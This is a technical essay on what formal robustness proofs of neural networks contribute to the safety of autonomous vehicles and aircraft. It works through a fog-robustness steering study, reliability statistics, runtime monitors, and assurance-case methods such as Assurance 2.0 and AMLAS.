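If a car's speed is v, the distance between its axles is L and its steering is off by a small angle Δδ, its heading drifts at a rate of v·Δδ/L. After t seconds the heading is off by v·Δδ·t/L, and the car moves sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives

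y = v²·T²·Δδ/(2L).

With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, setting y to 0.668 m gives

Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668/(8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians,

or about 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.012.

The researchers measured or set everything in this formula except T, the time a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. They fitted T using the steering error at which highway laps began to fail. Because the criterion is based partly on those laps, the verifier's agreement with them is weaker evidence than it looks. However, the researchers report that every highway verdict stays the same if T varies within a range whose top is 1.7 times its bottom, so the verdicts don't depend on a very precise value of T. The arterial road is a better test because they kept T at the highway value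 of 1.85 seconds.

### Choosing the images that a proof covers

The choice of images matters as much as the steering limit. Ghalan and colleagues point out that if engineers widen the usual region around one photograph until it contains a night-time image, it also contains images that no camera could produce. A network might fail on one of those, and engineers would learn nothing about night driving from the failed proof. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) notes that such regions also cannot directly represent a change in the camera's viewpoint.

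The steering study's blends of a clear and a degraded image instead form a set with a single parameter, the strength s:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_degraded − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1.

A pixel with brightness 0.2 in clear air and 0.6 in fog has brightness 0.4 at s = 0.5. The verifier handles one unknown number per position instead of thousands of pixel values. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces and computes bounds for each.

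The simulator rendered only the two end images, and a blend between them may not look like any possible fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) sets out the standard model, in which the share of an object's light that gets through uniform fog falls exponentially with distance. Fog with a visibility of 100 m lets through 74 per cent of the light from an object 10 m away and 5 per cent from one 100 m away. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images raises these figures to 87 and 52.5 per cent, but real fog thin enough to let through 87 per cent at 10 m would let through only 25 per cent at 100 m. The blend therefore makes distant objects much too clear for the amount of haze in the foreground. This may not affect the steering networks much, since they receive only a tight crop of the road, but the proof does not show whether it does.

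Blends of day and night have a similar problem. The simulator switches on the car's headlights at night, so an equal blend combines half the daylight with half-strength headlights.

The alternatives also have problems. Ghalan and colleagues considered pairs of real photographs, but the two photographs in each pair came from separate drives and differed in more than the weather. They excluded rain because the simulator renders it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests a learned image generator for effects such as snow, which no simple formula describes. A proof would then cover the images the generator can produce, and engineers would have to check that its snow affects the network as real snow does.

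### Do the certificates match the driving?

On each road, the team trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. Each network drove three laps in each condition at full strength, and failed if it left its lane even once. The table shows the farthest the car strayed from the lane's centre, compared with the 2.19 feet available, and whether the verifier certified the network.

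| Training | Condition | Highway: farthest from centre | Highway: certified | Arterial: farthest from centre | Arterial: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Clear | 0.91 ft | Trivially | 1.37 ft | Trivially |
| Clear only | Fog | 1.32 ft | Yes | Left lane | No |
| Clear only | Night | Left lane | No | Left lane | No |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | No | Left lane | No |
| Mixed | Clear | 0.39 ft | Trivially | 1.30 ft | Trivially |
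| Mixed | Fog | 0.37 ft | Yes | 1.95 ft | No |
| Mixed | Night | 0.85 ft | Yes | 1.00 ft | No |
| Mixed | Low sun | 0.54 ft | Yes | 2.19 ft | Yes |

The certificates for clear conditions are trivial because the verifier measures how far the steering deviates from its clear-weather value. In the other 12 comparisons, the verifier certified five networks, and all five stayed in their lanes. It rejected all five that left their lanes and two that did not. Rejecting a network that drives well is a safer mistake than certifying one that drives badly. But the arterial results, examined closely, weaken the case that the certificate itself keeps a car in its lane.

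The network trained only on clear images left its lane on every arterial lap in fog and in low sun. Yet its average steering error at full strength (s = 1) was only 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to larger errors at intermediate strengths, which reach 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60. But the cars were driving at s = 1, so errors at intermediate strengths cannot explain why they left their lanes.

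Something else must have gone wrong on those laps. Once a car drifts, its camera views the road from positions where nobody captured images, and the network may steer badly there. The steering errors may also have been in opposite directions in different places and cancelled out in the average. The study doesn't settle which of these happened. Either way, keeping the steering error within the tolerance at the strength being driven did not keep the car in its lane. A certificate adds limits at other strengths, which would not have helped these cars. The networks that failed verification were the right ones to reject, but the property they failed may not be what made them drive badly.

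An average can hide a large error on one stretch of road. Suppose fog has no effect at 120 of the 133 camera positions on the arterial road but pushes the steering off by ten times the tolerance at the other 13, all in a row. The average error is 0.98 times the tolerance, so the network passes. But those 13 positions take about 21 seconds to drive, and by the study's formula an error that large uses up the lane margin in about 0.6 seconds. The researchers averaged because a test based on the single worst image rejected networks that drove well. They still need a criterion that catches a sustained error on one stretch of road.

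In low sun, the certified network also came closer to leaving its lane than any other network that passed. It strayed 2.19 feet, which was the full distance available to the nearest hundredth of a foot. At night the same network strayed only 1.00 feet, less than in clear weather, but the verifier did not certify it for night driving. The steering limit assumes that the car starts in the centre of its lane, but this car strayed up to 1.30 feet even in clear weather.

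The verifier refused to certify the two networks that drove cleanly for a simpler reason. It let the strength vary along the road, while the strength stayed constant in each lap. The average error did not exceed the tolerance at any single strength, but some combinations of strengths push it to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These combinations are real counterexamples to the property, so no sound verifier could have certified the networks.

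It is less clear whether these combinations matter on a road. Fog varies along a road, but the camera positions are only about 14 m apart, and the strengths would have to vary in exactly the way that pushes the steering furthest in one direction. The result also depends on T. With T at 1.5 seconds, roughly the reaction time that Ghalan and colleagues cite for surprised drivers, the same combinations would fall to about 0.8 times the tolerance. On the other hand, the refusal in fog may reflect a real weakness. The team later trained 16 more networks on the mixed images and tested them against a stricter driving standard. None passed, and every network that reached the foggy laps failed on them.

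### The premises between a property and a safe vehicle

To get from "the property holds" to "the vehicle is safe", someone has to establish several further premises:

1. **The vehicle runs the network that the verifier analysed.** The weights, the arithmetic and the hardware all have to match closely enough for the property to survive.
2. **The network's inputs belong to the verified set.** A real fog that no blend resembles would break this premise, as would a camera position that the researchers never captured.
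3. **The network behaves well at the points from which the property measures change.** A small deviation from bad steering is still bad steering.
4. **If every output satisfies the property, the vehicle avoids the hazard over time.** This premise failed for the ACAS Xu networks, whose proved properties allow a series of turns into an intruder's path.
5. **The vehicle and everything around it move as the model assumes.** Bak and Tran's intruder never turns, and the simulated car always drives at about 20 mph.
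6. **The vehicle starts in a state from which it can still avoid the hazard.** The slow drone that turned as soon as it could was already too late.
7. **Avoiding the specified hazard is enough.** A car can stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian.

Engineers don't always need all of these premises. If a property specifies the correct output, they don't need a separate premise about good behaviour at a reference point. The method of Teuber and colleagues proves that the system avoids the hazard over time, so engineers don't have to assume it. But that proof uses a model of the vehicle's motion and a set of safe starting states, so they still need evidence that both fit the real vehicle.

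A defender of the strong claim could correctly say that the drone's near-collisions show only that researchers had proved the wrong properties. Better properties would have exposed the faults before anyone flew the system. But an engineer who had only the 130 proofs could not have told from them that something was missing. She would have had to study how the drone moves, both to discover the gap and to find the right property.

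## How much confidence a proof adds

If an engineer is unsure whether she has proved the right properties, running the system to measure its failure rate is not always a practical alternative. For cars, this takes a very large fleet, and it is infeasible at the failure rates aviation requires.

### What running without failure can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is about e<sup>−pn</sup>. If that chance is below 5 per cent and the system gets through the n hours anyway, a tester can reject the rate p with 95 per cent confidence. Setting e<sup>−pn</sup> equal to 0.05 gives

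n = ln 20/p ≈ 3/p.

For failures that could destroy an aircraft, the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, every condition must be rarer than about one in a billion hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, 300 times the fleet's total flight hours.

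Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. This included methods that extrapolate from the faults developers find and fix, and designs in which several separately written programs back each other up. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An assessor who tests a system for a thousand hours and then expects it to run for a million must have expected about a million before the test began. A proof is an obvious candidate for the basis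 of that earlier belief.

Cars need less evidence because human drivers set a lower standard. The US has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that some comparisons with human drivers would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that developers cannot establish a car's safety by test-driving before they release it.

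Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, replied that testers could count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in most crashes, and about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. This assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. Crash rates would overstate the safety of a car that crashed rarely but failed to brake when it did crash.

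Waymo, which runs one of the largest driverless fleets, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By late October, its parent company's chief executive put its autonomous mileage above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but even no deaths in 271 million miles would barely be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the national average.

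Waymo gathered this evidence with members of the public already on board, and it kept changing its software along the way, although the 3/p rule strictly applies only to a system that stays the same. The distance is also small by aviation's standard. At an average of 20 mph, 300 million miles takes 15 million hours, which is 0.5% of 3 billion hours.

### Where the remaining failures come from

A *demand* is an occasion on which a component has to produce an output that matters for safety. Let c be the chance that a demand lies in the verified set and the assumptions behind the proof hold. Let s be the chance that an output on such a demand is unsafe even though it satisfies the proved property, and u the failure rate on all other demands. The chance of a failure per demand is then

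c·s + (1 − c)·u.

The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Case | c | s | u | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.99 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Property rules out every unsafe output | 0.99 | 0 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Larger verified set | 0.999 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
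| Better behaviour elsewhere | 0.99 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |

At the starting point, about 91 per cent of failures come from the 1 per cent of demands that the proof doesn't cover. Extending the proof to nine-tenths of the uncovered demands would cut total failures to less than a fifth of their original number, while a stronger theorem about the demands already covered would make little difference.

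Proving a property affects the failure rate an engineer can justifiably claim, but not how often the network fails, because the network is unchanged. Suppose her tests before the proof justified only s = 10<sup>−4</sup>, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. If the proved property rules out nearly all dangerous outputs, she can lower s to 10<sup>−6</sup> and claim a total ten times lower. If the property has little to do with the hazard, as with most of the ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks, she has no grounds for lowering s, and the proof adds almost no confidence.

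The value of c depends heavily on the kind of input. A collision-avoidance network has five inputs, so engineers can cover whole ranges of distances and speeds, and c can be close to 1. For local robustness around stored photographs, c is practically zero, because a new camera image almost never matches a stored one to within one brightness step in 255 at every pixel.

Engineers can estimate c by recording demands in operation and counting those outside the verified set. Suppose they want (1 − c)·u to be one in a billion. They could show that at most one demand in a million falls outside the set, which takes 3 million recorded demands without an exception, and that the component fails on at most one in a thousand of the demands outside, which takes 3,000 failure-free trials. But if one demand in a million falls outside the set, collecting 3,000 of them in operation takes about 3 billion demands,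 as many as testing without the proof. This approach therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers can stage the outside demands, on a test track or in a simulator, and if the staged demands resemble the ones that occur in operation.

Another difficulty with c is that it combines two kinds of doubt. Unfamiliar fog undermines the proof on days with such fog, but a bug in the verifier may undermine it on every demand at once. Averaging over many demands does not reduce that second doubt.

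### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby deal with all-or-nothing doubt by asking how likely it is that software has no dangerous faults at all. The problem arose in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was faultless, so it was allowed to fail on up to one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that someone might reasonably believe its design has no faults.

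With two ordinary channels, engineers cannot just multiply the failure rates to find how often both fail together. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in a thousand. Even if nothing else links their failures, both fail on a hundredth of the hard demands, which is one demand in 10,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would give one in a million.

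Multiplication does work if the second channel's number is a probability of *imperfection*. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p<sub>B</sub> the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system is safe whenever A works, and also whenever B is perfect. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

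= P(A fails | B is imperfect) · P(B is imperfect)

= p<sub>A</sub> · p<sub>B</sub>.

The first line is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The last line uses independence. B's imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make the present demand more likely to be a hard one, and A's chance of failing remains p<sub>A</sub>.

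This argument takes both probabilities as known, and in practice assessors have only beliefs about them. Those beliefs can be linked. If A fails in testing, an assessor may start to wonder whether the developers misunderstood what both channels are for. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into a separate term C, the probability of a flaw common to both channels, and treat it as certain to cause a failure:

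P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · p<sub>A</sub> · p<sub>B</sub>.

Their example uses C = 10<sup>−5</sup>, p<sub>A</sub> = 10<sup>−3</sup> and p<sub>B</sub> = 10<sup>−2</sup>. Adding C to the product of p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> gives about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> were both 10<sup>−4</sup>, their product would be only 10<sup>−8</sup>, but C would keep the total above 10<sup>−5</sup>. Where C dominates, better proofs about B barely reduce the total. An alternative by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo drops C and works with confidence levels. Assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts", so one who is 95 per cent sure of one bound and 90 per cent sure of the other can be 85 per cent sure of their product.

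No one can directly test for a p<sub>B</sub> of 10<sup>−2</sup>, and some safety specialists object to attaching numbers to such beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby reply that aviation already depends on something similar. Regulators accept software for functions that may fail only once in a billion hours, although no one has tested it for that long. In their view, careful development and review give grounds for believing that the software has no dangerous faults, and its record in service has borne this out.

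In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that a whole fleet would probably never have a failure. Quasi-perfection is easier to believe of real software, which may contain a fault that almost nothing triggers.

### Why a robust network is not perfect

Perfect software never causes a critical failure, however long it runs. A valid proof of correctness does not guarantee perfection, because the specification may be wrong. Rushby, in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, therefore judges perfection against the critical claims in the system's assurance case rather than the software's own requirements.

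Local robustness falls much further short. A network can satisfy its robustness property and still fail, either because a demand lies outside the verified set or because the property permits a dangerous output. The first line of the derivation no longer holds, since the system can fail even when B has the property. Independence no longer follows either, because whether a demand lies in the verified set depends on the demand, and those outside it may be the same ones on which A tends to fail. In the example with two ordinary channels, if the hard 1 per cent of demands are the ones outside the verified set, a robust backup network could still fail together with A on one demand in 10,000.

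A learned component might count as possibly perfect if it has few inputs and engineers have derived the property from the vehicle's motion. The two successful proofs by Teuber and colleagues come closest, though they hold only for intruders in level flight. In most designs, a network belongs in channel A, where a robustness proof can help justify a lower p<sub>A</sub>.

### Updating from a partial belief

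The probability of perfection also helps to combine a proof with a record of running without failure. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* notes that it can help assess the chance that a system never fails in its lifetime. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 demands has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100,000 demands without failure, while one that is 99 per cent likely to be perfect has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting through any number.

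Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a full set of beliefs about how likely every possible failure rate is, and updates it on the evidence. Few assessors hold beliefs that detailed, and inventing the missing parts can affect the result. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence justifies, such as a probability θ that the system is perfect. The method then updates every prior consistent with that statement and takes the most pessimistic result. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use a Bayesian approach of this kind in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* to track how belief in perfection should change as a system runs without failing.

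A simple case shows how it works. The assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most p. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate just above p, because that rate breaks the claim and is the hardest to detect by testing. After n hours without failure, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ/(θ + (1 − θ) · e<sup>−pn</sup>).

An assessor who starts with θ = 0.5 needs 2.9 billion failure-free hours to be 95 per cent confident of a rate no worse than one failure per billion hours, almost the same as under the 3/p rule. With θ = 0.9 she needs about 750 million, and with θ = 0.1 about 5.1 billion. Ten million hours, the lifetime of Littlewood and Rushby's fleet, would raise her confidence only from 90 to 90.1 per cent. At this failure rate, nearly all her confidence has to come from θ, which rests on proof, analysis and review. For a rate of one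 failure in 10,000 demands, 30,000 failure-free demands would raise her confidence from 50 to 95 per cent, so she can rely mainly on testing.

A robustness theorem raises θ only to the extent that it rules out ways the network could cause harm, no matter how sure the engineer is that the theorem is true.

The worst-case prior is pessimistic because the assessor has stated few beliefs. Critics might find it absurd, since nobody really believes that the failure rate sits just above the limit. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) acknowledges that such priors are "degenerate", and shows that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor's stated beliefs become more complete.

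The formula still assumes that each hour of testing is an independent trial. Testers learn less about a car's failure rate by driving it down the same street a thousand times than by driving it down a thousand different streets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation, and warns that ignoring those doubts can make the result far too optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops the same approach.

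Researchers have applied conservative Bayesian inference to road tests of autonomous vehicles and, more recently, to neural networks themselves. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Xingyu Zhao and colleagues propose that verification and other development work should supply the partial prior, which failure-free operation then updates. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021), Zhao, Wei Huang and colleagues divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong in each, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. This amounts to the coverage formula with thousands of terms instead of two. It gives robustness results a clear role in a reliability estimate, but the weights have to come from a model of what the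 network will meet in operation, and for camera images that model is at least as hard to check as the network.

### A verified monitor over an unverified network

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and instead verify a simple backup controller and the monitor that switches to it. Lui Sha described this design, called *Simplex*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. The monitor switches to the simple controller if the machine is about to leave the states from which that controller can keep it safe. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, sets out this kind of arrangement under the name *runtime assurance*.

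Littlewood and Rushby's argument applies to the monitor. The network may break a safety rule at a rate F, but the system fails only if the monitor also misses it. If P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M the rate of failures due to parts that both share, such as sensors, then

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F·P.

Suppose F is one in 10,000 hours and P is one in a thousand. The product is one in 10 million hours, and testers can establish F in about 30,000 hours of testing. Neither number requires a proof about the network. The strongest case for formal proof in a system with a learned component is for proving the checking code, because a few hundred lines of it can plausibly be perfect and a trained network usually can't. Aviation guidance reflects the same reasoning, suggesting that developers can reach level A, the strictest of five grades of rigour, by pairing a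 main channel developed to level C with a monitor developed to level A.

The design removes the need to trust the network to avoid whatever the monitor checks for, but the monitor has to check for the right thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft really did roll faster than that, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays. The monitor met its specification, so proving it correct would not have prevented the reset.

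False alarms like this one are a new kind of failure that the monitor introduces. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that if a false alarm is dangerous, the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise one. Designers who try to suppress false alarms can make a system miss real faults. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, a faulty computer stopped sending commands to the fuel pumps, and two engines ran dry with plenty of fuel in other tanks. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think monitoring the distribution of fuel among the tanks would have caught the problem much earlier and with few false alarms.

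Shared sensors limit what any monitor can do. If a steering network and its monitor use the same camera, glare can blind both. That failure counts toward M, and no proof about the monitor's code reduces it. Perception is even harder to monitor. *Science of Safe AI* names the lack of ground truth during operation as the main limit on runtime monitoring. A monitor can easily check whether a car is too close to an object that its radar has measured. To check whether a pedestrian detector has missed someone, the monitor would have to detect pedestrians too, so it would no longer be simple.

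The fallback needs enough time to act and a safe place to take the vehicle. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 m to stop, plus 10 m if the switch takes half a second. If the monitor triggers the switch only when an obstacle is 30 m away, the car can't stop in time, even if the switch itself is reliable. If the monitor intervenes much earlier, the car will brake for obstacles that the network would have steered around, and a car behind may hit it.

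If a monitor can detect inputs outside the verified set, it can also complement a robustness proof by switching to the fallback only for those inputs. In the first row of the table, a fallback that fails on one in 100,000 demands outside the set would replace u = 10<sup>−3</sup> with 10<sup>−5</sup> and cut the total tenfold, to about 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. But the fallback would have to take over on one demand in a hundred, which may be tolerable for a car but much less so for an aircraft still rolling along a runway, as in Paul and colleagues' example.

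## How an assurance case argues from evidence to safety

Engineers usually have several kinds of evidence about a system, such as proofs, test results, service records and verified monitors. An *assurance case* is a written argument that this evidence justifies believing the system is acceptably safe. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a *safety case*. The standard for Goal Structuring Notation, quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), ties the argument to "a defined application in a defined environment", so a case for one road does not automatically cover another.

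### The parts of the argument

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stays in its lane". *Evidence* is a record of what people observed or calculated, such as a test report. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. *Context* specifies what the claim is about, such as which car and which road. An *assumption* is a statement used in the argument without support.

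The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described arguments of this kind in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. This step relies on a *warrant* that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the nationality laws are its *backing*. The conclusion has a *qualifier*, "presumably", and a *rebuttal* that lists exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

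In the fog study, the verifier's report is the grounds and "the car stays in its lane" is the claim. The warrant is that a steering error below the limit cannot take the car out of its lane, and its backing is the formula for the car's sideways movement. Most of the doubt concerns the warrant, but someone who sees only the report and the claim could easily miss it.

*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) represents such an argument as a tree. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists its six elements. Goals are claims, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom. Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side. In the paper's example, the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch argues that engineers have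 dealt with every identified hazard, on the assumption that they have identified them all. If they missed one, the system could be dangerous even if every other box on that branch is correct.

### A case for driving in fog

Suppose the top claim is that the steering network does not cause the car to leave its lane in fog. The context is driving at 20 mph on a highway without intersections, like the one in the fog study, in fog no denser than the simulator's. The claim breaks into five subclaims.

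| | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | In clear air, the network keeps the car near the centre of its lane | Laps in clear air |
| B | No combination of fog strengths in the verified set shifts the average steering by more than 0.84 degrees | The robustness proof |
| C | A car that drives as A describes stays in its lane if fog shifts its average steering by no more than that | The formula for sideways movement, laps in fog |
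| D | Real fog shifts the steering no more than the fog in the verified set does | Images from real fog |
| E | The car runs the network that the verifier analysed and carries out its commands on time | File comparisons, tests on the car |

The proof is evidence only for B. The study by Ghalan and colleagues also provides evidence for A and some for C, but none for D or E, because it took place entirely in a simulator.

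A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, an *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the conclusion might be false even if the premises are true. The proof leaves at least these standing:

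| Defeater | Subclaim | Evidence that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier may have a bug | B | A second verifier, or a written proof and a program that checks it |
| A small average can hide a large error on one stretch of road | C | A proof that limits the error on every short stretch |
| On the arterial road, a network left its lane in fog although its average error at that strength was within the limit | C | Closed-loop analysis, laps that start off-centre |
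| Highway laps helped to set the steering limit, so they are weak evidence for it | C | Laps on highways that played no part in setting it |
| Blended images show distant objects too clearly | D | Clear and foggy photographs from the same position, for example from a parked car as fog forms |
| Rounding or file conversion may change the network's output | E | Limits on rounding error, comparison of outputs |
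| The simulated car receives every steering command on schedule, but a real car may not | E | Timing tests on the car's own hardware |

The arterial failure rebuts the claim, the doubt about the highway laps undermines the evidence, and the doubt about averages undercuts the inference from evidence to claim. A stronger proof of B could remove only the doubt about averages, and it would have to prove a different property to do so.

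An assurance case can also fail when the system is used outside the context the case assumes. Ghalan and colleagues investigated why robustness to fog was harder to certify on the arterial road than on the highway. They ruled out network size, image resolution and an unlucky training run, which left the road itself as the remaining explanation. More of the arterial road is straight, but its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. Even a sound case for the highway would therefore need new evidence to cover a road with tighter bends.

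*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) observes that people search for defeaters without much structure, and sorts real examples into seven categories to guide the search. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes measuring progress by the share of defeaters that engineers have resolved. If they resolved the three about the verifier, rounding and timing, the fog case would score 3 out of 7, although the most serious defeaters would remain. Adding ten trivial defeaters and dismissing them all would raise the score to 13 out of 17. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording how severe each defeater is and why anyone dismissed it.

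### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for such arguments. In current practice, subclaims often support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step from subclaims to a claim to be *deductive*, meaning that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. People would then use judgement mainly at the bottom of the tree, where they decide whether the evidence is good enough to accept a subclaim.

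Making a step deductive usually requires an extra subclaim. For instance, an argument that deals with hazards one by one needs the subclaim that the list of hazards is complete. If engineers have no evidence for that subclaim yet, they still write it down and leave it visibly unsupported. In the fog case, an engineer could have argued that the proof strongly suggests the top claim, without stating C and D. A deductive argument requires her to state them, so reviewers can challenge them.

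The whole case is acceptable only if it is *indefeasible*, meaning that the people responsible have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the procedure as gathering evidence that either refutes or sustains each doubt, or "defeater". If the evidence sustains a defeater, the team must change the argument or the system. Small doubts may remain if the team has examined and consciously accepted them.

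The fog case would fail this standard because a network left its lane on the arterial road. If the engineers restricted the context to highways, they would also have to explain why the same failure cannot happen there, and the study does not establish what caused it.

Indefeasibility also depends on how hard people have looked for doubts. The designers of the missile warning system, for example, had not identified the moon as a source of doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that a separate team write a *countercase*, an argument that the top claim is false. That team has an easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

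They also ask whether evidence can tell a claim apart from its opposite. If c is the claim and e the evidence, one measure they discuss is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The measure is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if the evidence is equally likely either way. In the fog study's 12 informative comparisons, the verifier certified five of the seven cases in which the car kept its lane and none of the five in which it didn't. Taking these shares as probabilities gives (5/7 − 0)/(5/7 + 0) = 1, so the certificate looks like perfect evidence that the car will keep its lane in the simulator.

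However, five failures are very few. Even if the verifier wrongly certified 45 per cent of bad cases, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of certifying none of five. With that error rate, the measure falls to about 0.23. The five failures also came from only two networks, so they are not fully independent trials. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula and prefer to use it as a prompt to ask what else could have produced the evidence.

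### AMLAS, a method for learned components

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a method designed for learned components at the University of York. It has six stages, and each produces part of the safety case:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers use the system's hazards to decide what the component must do. For example, it must locate pedestrians at a crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
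2. **Requirements.** They translate this into requirements for the model, such as placing a feature within 5 pixels of its true position. They must include requirements for both performance and robustness, and check that meeting them would keep the system safe.
3. **Data.** They specify data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep a separate set for verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, test it and record why they chose its design.
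5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the whole system and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. If the case assumes daylight, the car might measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk.

Robustness is therefore a requirement at stage 2, and a proof of it can serve as evidence at stage 5. The proof is optional, since tests alone can support a robustness requirement. Like *Science of Safe AI*, Hawkins and colleagues doubt that a proof about small pixel changes shows much about how a network performs in rain. They require engineers to justify how they translate each safety requirement into a formal property.

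The weak point is the claim at stage 5 that the formal model represents the real network and that the assumptions about its surroundings are valid. In the fog case, this claim covers D and much of E. The guidance includes a box for the claim but does not develop it, so engineers have to work out the hardest part of the argument themselves.

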